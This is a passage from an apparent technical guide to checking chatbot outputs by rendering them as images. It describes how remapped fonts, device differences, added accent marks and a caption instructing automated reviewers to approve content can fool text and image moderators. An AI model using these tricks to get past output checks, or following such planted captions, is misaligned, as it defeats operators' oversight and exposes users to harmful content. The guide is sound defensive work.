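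The operator still has to know how many harmful outputs the router misses, and random sampling is unlikely to show this. If five of the 980,000 outputs that skip the image check are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. A more practical method is to mix known test drawings, including some filled with ordinary prose, into the router's input and count how many it selects.

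## Fonts, rendering differences and misleading images

An image check can fail even when the router picks the right outputs and the reader is accurate. The check may render a different image from the one on the user's screen, or render the right image but misread something a person would understand. Web pages, SVG drawings and PDF files carry the most risk because the output determines much of its own appearance.

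### Fonts that draw a different letter

A font contains a table that maps code points to glyphs, but a glyph may not match the character its code point represents. For example, a font can draw a *c* for the code point of *b*, so a file containing the word "bat" displays as "cat", while a text check is run on "bat".

This hardly matters in plain chat, because the application picks the font. HTML and SVG can include a font or refer to one on another server, and a PDF usually embeds its fonts so that the page looks the same on every computer. A chatbot is unlikely to write out a font file character by character, but it may copy a reference to one from an existing page. An agent that can run code can build a PDF with any font it has.

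In March 2026 the security company LayerX published a test in which 11 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, judged a web page safe although its font displayed dangerous instructions. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with remapped fonts on six platforms and found that most systems that extract PDF text were vulnerable, while OCR-based ones were robust. In both tests the deceptive file was an input to the assistant. A text check on a model's own HTML or PDF output would face the same mismatch between the underlying and displayed text. There seem to be no figures on how often models produce such files.

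The mismatch is harder to notice when the stored text looks normal. Tritium, a maker of legal software, gave AI agents contracts with custom fonts (*Noroboto*, 2026). When the font turned a contract's entire stored text into gibberish, the strongest models noticed, rendered the page and read it with OCR. When the page showed "Maryland" but the file stored "Delaware", every platform tested reported Delaware as the governing law of a Word document, and most did so for a PDF. Tritium suspects that agents avoid the extra processing OCR requires as long as the text seems plausible. A router that looks only for strange strings would also miss this mismatch, so it should send any file that includes its own fonts to the image check.

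A font can also make a string that contains instructions for a chatbot look harmless when rendered. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used this to make chatbots pass on planted messages when a user asked about a document. The chatbots passed on company slogans in up to 70 per cent of trials with PDFs and 47 per cent with web pages, and political messages in 63 and 20 per cent. The message appears in the chatbot's answer as ordinary text, so an output check can read it but may not flag a slogan.

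### Loading the same font as the user

Rendering exposes a remapped font only if the checker loads that font:

| | Word in the file | Word in the checker's image | Word on the user's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker loads the file's font | bat | cat | cat |
| Checker uses its own font | bat | bat | cat |

In the second row, the text check and the image check agree, and the consistency test finds no problem. This is arguably worse than having no image check, because the operator has two results that appear to confirm each other.

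A PDF with embedded fonts causes little trouble because an ordinary PDF renderer uses them. PhantomLint, for example, caught a deceptive font in its tests. Web pages are harder to check because their fonts may be on another server. A checker without network access can't load such a font, so it falls back on a default one and draws the encoded word, "bat". If the checker does have access, the server could send it a harmless font and send users a different one, as cloaking sites do with search engines, or swap the file after the check.

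The simplest remedy is to remove every font reference from the output and display it in the service's own fonts. If a customer needs a particular font, the service can download it once, test it, and give the same copy to the checker and the user.

LayerX recommends inspecting the font's table for abnormal links, and Tritium built a prototype that tests the font by drawing it. The program draws 80 letters and digits, reads them with OCR and treats anything less than a perfect match as a possible deception. An honest font passed, and one that swapped M and D failed. However, a perfect match is a demanding standard. If the OCR misreads one character in a thousand and the errors are independent, the share of honest fonts that fail is

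1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8 per cent. The OCR also has no context to help it tell a zero from a letter O. A service can reduce the nuisance by testing each font file once and storing the result. The prototype covers only unaccented Latin letters and digits, so it would miss a font that misdraws Cyrillic letters or a decimal point.

Font mismatches can also have innocent causes that don't justify blocking a file. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose pages looked correct but whose text layer had changed capital V, I and X to lowercase in about 175 places, producing "COvID-19" and "SUv". A case-insensitive comparison would miss these errors. *Obfuscated PDF*, a set of notes on document software, explains how an author can deliberately make text hard to copy to deter plagiarism.

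### Fonts that OCR can't recognise

A font can also link every code point to the right letter but draw that letter in an unusual shape. In *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh designed three such fonts to stop students from copying exam questions out of screenshots. They asked four AI tools to transcribe text set in these fonts. The table shows the approximate percentage of characters each tool recognised, and how easy people found the text to read, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

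| Font | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Ease for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Custom font 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Custom font 2 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Custom font 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 2 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that custom fonts cause little difficulty for modern OCR. Their results support this for three of the tools on the first two fonts, but ChatGPT failed on all three fonts, and every tool except Gemini failed on the third. People also found the third font hard to read, which limits its use for delivering a message.

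Strange letter shapes mislead only the image check, because the code points are correct and a text check reads the words as usual. A service that replaced its text check with an image check would lose this protection.

### When two screens show different pictures

Even a font that isn't designed to mislead can look different on different systems. *Text rendering allows fingerprinting* (arthuredelstein, 2015), by a contributor to the Tor Browser project, showed that Ubuntu, OS X and Windows drew the same web text in the same font differently. Differences in how letters are smoothed rarely change what a person reads, but the differences in the table can.

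| Difference | What may change for the user | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing font or glyph | Columns shift, or a symbol or empty box replaces a letter | Supply the fonts with the page |
| Line width | Lines wrap in other places | Fix the width of code blocks |
| Emoji width | The rest of the line moves sideways | Supply one emoji font |
| Text direction | Words or letters change order | Remove direction controls that the language doesn't need |
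| Dark mode | Text appears or disappears | Set text and background colours together |
| Screen size | Text shrinks, moves or disappears | Remove conditional styles, or render at two sizes |
| Browser engine | Spacing and default styles change | Render complex pages in a second engine |

Programs handle missing glyphs differently. In Tritium's tests, LibreOffice replaced them with Wingdings symbols, while many other programs show an empty box. If the checker and the user have different fonts, the same text may appear as a word to one and as symbols to the other.

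Emoji can disrupt a drawing even in a monospaced font. Some consist of several characters linked by invisible joiners, so a newer device may show a family of three as one picture while an older one shows three separate people. If each picture takes two columns, everything to the right of the family sits four columns further over on the older device, which is the distance between the two stems of the H in the first section.

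Programs also differ in how they order text containing direction controls, and deletion characters work only in some settings, such as text printed by Python, according to Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues' website *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes how direction controls can make source code appear in a different order from the one the computer follows. After a 99-day disclosure process, dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories received patches. Code from a chatbot may therefore look different in the chat window than in the editor where the user pastes it.

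### How often web pages differ

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI tools recreate web pages from screenshots, then displayed 203 of the results in nine combinations of device and browser. Using Chrome on Windows as the reference, they found a visible fault in at least one other combination for 68 per cent of the AI-generated pages, compared with 40 per cent of 60 pages written by people.

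Nearly all the faults came from changing the device. Of the AI-made pages, 67.5 per cent failed only when compared between desktop and phone, and 1.0 per cent only when compared between desktop browsers. In 42 per cent of the faulty comparisons, the page had shrunk until its text was too small to read. In 23 per cent, content ran past the edge of its box or screen, and in 5.5 per cent, elements overlapped and hid text or buttons.

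The study shows that a desktop image is a poor record of what a phone user sees. It counted display faults rather than changes of meaning, so it doesn't show that users often read different messages. Checking a second screen size seems more useful than checking a second browser, at least for simple pages without interactive parts, like those in the study.

Forty-six per cent of the faulty pages lacked or misused the tag that controls page width on phones. A service could add that tag before rendering and deliver the corrected page. Some pages would still overflow because their code also sets fixed widths.

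Comparing two renderings doesn't always need a vision-language model. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that compares page structure and simple features of the screenshots. It reached an F1 score of 0.90 and took 0.13 seconds per comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 from the page structure alone, and both scored lower when they also received the screenshots. Each comparison with these models cost roughly 9 to 14 cents, depending on the model and whether it received screenshots. An operator could use a similar program to compare the visible text at two screen sizes, and send the second image to the reader only if the text differs.

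*XBIDetective* (Grewal, Graham and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, to compare Firefox and Chrome screenshots. It identified differences between the browsers with 79 per cent accuracy on 1,052 websites taken from reports of possible display bugs. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of about one in five is too high for a tool that decides which images to skip.

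### Styles that change with the reader

A designer can also deliberately make a page show different content on different devices, because style rules can depend on screen size. Designers use such rules to fit a page to a phone. Engert (2020), in *Product decision regarding HTML/CSS email and digital signatures*, warned fellow developers of the email program Thunderbird that someone who knows which devices two people use can send an email that shows each of them different text. One person may then sign a reply containing words that only the other can see.

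Thunderbird 78 removed only conditional and imported styles from messages. Users complained about damaged layouts, and a bug in the new code cut off the contents of some messages. Engert still preferred to keep the protection. A model's HTML output would probably suffer less, since the service can tell the model in advance which styles it may use.

Lutra Security's *Kobold letters* demonstrated emails that look harmless to the first recipient but show new text after forwarding, because the mail program places them inside a different page structure. Gmail removed all styling from forwarded messages, which stopped one version of the trick but also revealed text that the styling had hidden. Cleaning can uncover or delete words, so a service that cleans its outputs should render and check the cleaned version.

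A page may also change while the user is looking at it. Nguyen and colleagues blurred a page except for a small area around the mouse pointer. People rated the text easy to read, but all four AI tools recognised only about 5 per cent of it, because a screenshot captures a single moment. Grewal and colleagues took five screenshots at one-second intervals to find moving parts of a page. That would help with animations, but not with text that becomes readable only when the user points at it. Removing scripts, animations and pointer effects is more reliable.

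### Making the pictures match

The surest way to show the user what the service checked is to send the checked image itself. This suits a doubtful drawing made of text characters, because the user needs only the picture. It is a bad way to deliver code or long answers, because the user can't copy or search the text, and a screen reader can't read it unless the service supplies the words separately.

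For most outputs, a normalised version is a better compromise. The service rebuilds the page with its own fonts and a short list of permitted styles, leaves out hidden text, and gives the same version to the checker and the user. The user loses some of the design but can still copy the text. Customers who ask a model to build complete websites won't accept this, because the design is what they asked for.

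Those pages need several renderings. Combining desktop and phone sizes, light and dark themes, and two browser engines gives eight images, any of which could cause a false alarm. It makes sense to drop the second engine first, because browsers alone rarely caused faults in the study by Guo and colleagues. The remaining four images still cover only the conditions the operator thought of, so removing conditional rules is safer wherever the customer can do without them.

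### Accent marks

Matching the rendered images doesn't help if the OCR model misreads them. Boucher and colleagues showed this by adding accent marks to comments checked by IBM's toxicity classifier. They rendered each comment, read the image with TrOCR and passed only the OCR text to the classifier. It classified 87.6 per cent of ordinary comments correctly, but accuracy fell to 31.8 per cent with up to five added marks. Two marks were enough to push accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

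The classifier rated some marked insults as harmless and some harmless comments, such as one promising a reply on a talk page, as toxic. In a survey with 194 usable responses, 94 to 99 per cent of respondents correctly judged each of six comments that the classifier got wrong. The researchers picked these comments by hand and chose fairly mild insults.

An attacker would have a harder task in practice, because a chatbot user normally learns only whether an answer arrived, while the researchers' program tried many combinations of marks and used the classifier's scores to improve them. Limiting repeated attempts and keeping scores private would slow such a search. TrOCR dates from 2021, but the problem isn't confined to it. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that accent marks disrupted OCR-based document models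 more than random edits did.

Boucher and colleagues advise removing such marks from the string before rendering. Unicode stores them as separate characters, called combining marks, that attach to the letter before them. The published rule removes the 112 code points in the main block of these marks, including all those used in the experiments. The researchers count 256 combining marks of this kind in Unicode, so an operator should cover the other blocks as well.

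### Languages that need their marks

Removing accents changes the meaning of words in many languages. In Spanish, *año* means "year" but *ano* means "anus", so a filter that drops the tilde could flag a message about someone's age. In Vietnamese, *ma*, *má* and *mạ* mean "ghost", "mother" and "rice seedling".

The damage depends on how the string stores each letter. Unicode allows *ñ* to be stored as a single code point or as an *n* followed by a combining tilde. The two look the same, but the published rule leaves the first unchanged and strips the tilde from the second. Software can merge letters and marks into single code points beforehand, which protects most Spanish and Vietnamese text. But this also protects any hostile mark that forms a recognised letter, such as an umlaut added to a *u* in an English insult.

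Merging letters and marks into single code points doesn't work for every language. Yoruba uses some letters with both a dot below and a tone mark, and Unicode has no single code point for those combinations. Many Hindi vowels are also written as combining marks. They are outside the published rule's range, but a broader rule that removed every combining mark would delete them and make the text unreadable.

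A service with international users can display the original message and screen two copies for harmful content, one with its diacritical marks and one without. If only the stripped copy looks harmful, the service can check whether the marks belong to the message's language. An accent on every third letter is normal in Vietnamese but suspicious in English.

Boucher and colleagues suggest retraining the model that reads the images where stripping would do too much harm, but they warn that it may then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer read. *ArmorOCR* (2026) trained a model on deliberately misleading text images and improved its results on them by 27.3 per cent, while its scores on three ordinary OCR benchmarks stayed about the same.

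*Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a blind spot in vision-language models for words whose characters are broken up, fused or partly hidden, which people readily recognise. Removing accents from the string doesn't help when an SVG file draws a word in broken strokes.

Rendering plain text rules out one well-known kind of attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) studies pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but make a model misread an image. The renderer sets every pixel of plain text, so an attacker can influence the image only through the available characters. SVG drawings and embedded pictures give an attacker much finer control, and a service should treat them like any other untrusted image.

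### Instructions aimed at the reader

A vision-language model can mistake text on the page for part of its instructions, a problem called prompt injection. For example, an output might contain a harmful drawing captioned with an instruction for automated reviewers to approve it. A person would find the caption odd, but the model might follow it.

The vision-language model that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested followed instructions planted in rendered documents, but it was answering questions, and there seems to be no published test of a model acting as an output moderator. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) found that built-in OCR ability made models more resistant to harmful requests written into images. But being better at reading text in an image doesn't necessarily make a model better at ignoring instructions in that text.

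Xiong and colleagues mention two defences for text systems: StruQ, which separates trusted prompts from user data, and FATH, which marks them with coded tags. An image check already has some separation, because the operator types the question and the output arrives as a picture. But the model processes both together, so the typed question should state that everything in the image is material to judge and that no words in it can change the task. This probably helps, but it relies on the same model that the caption is meant to mislead.

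Limiting the reader's role gives firmer protection. The reader needs no tools, no access to other conversations and no power to release an output. The service can accept only a fixed set of answers and treat anything else as a failed check. It can also keep a flag from the text check even when the image check passes the output. A successful instruction can then hide only what the text check misses, though this still includes a word drawn in asterisks.

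For such drawings, a second, shrunken view is useful because it makes a caption in ordinary type illegible, so the model may see the harmful content without the instruction. A conventional OCR program or a trained image classifier is another safeguard, since neither follows instructions written in English. Each has the weaknesses described in earlier sections, but those weaknesses don't make it vulnerable to the caption.

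The text check can also look for sentences that address a moderator. Ordinary answers rarely contain them, and when they do, the user has usually asked about prompt injection. The service should examine such an output more closely but should not block it for that sentence alone.

### Protecting the renderer

A browser that renders untrusted HTML runs someone else's instructions on the operator's machine. Switching off scripts and network access reduces the risk, but one wrong setting or browser bug can undo that protection, so the operator should also isolate the whole process.

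Remote content is the most obvious danger. A page can make the browser load an image, style or font from any address, including addresses inside the operator's own network that outsiders can't reach. Email programs have long treated this as a risk, and one of Engert's colleagues points out that Thunderbird blocks remote content by default, even though this changes how messages look. For a moderation service, it is best to run the renderer in a container or virtual machine with no network route. That machine should hold no passwords, keys or customer files, so there is nothing to steal if a page breaks out of the browser.

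A page can also use up the machine's resources. Even short HTML can do this, because a single style rule can make a page a million pixels tall. At 800 pixels wide and four bytes per pixel, that image would need 3.2 gigabytes of memory. An SVG file can repeat one shape many thousands of times, and a script can run forever. The operator therefore has to limit image size, memory, processor time and the number of processes, and stop the job from outside when it exceeds a limit. Limiting the number of rendering jobs per user keeps one person from delaying everyone else's checks.

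An output that exceeds the limits should stay withheld, like any output whose check is unfinished. If only the part of the image within the maximum height were judged, people could put harmful content below it. Discarding the browser's state after each job keeps one customer's output from affecting or appearing in another's.

If restrictions apply only to the checker, a remote image that its isolated browser blocks could still show the user a page of harmful text. The service can prevent this with a content security policy, a set of rules that limits what a page may load or run in the user's browser. If the policy forbids the same scripts and outside files that the checker blocks, the user's browser and the checker work from the same material.
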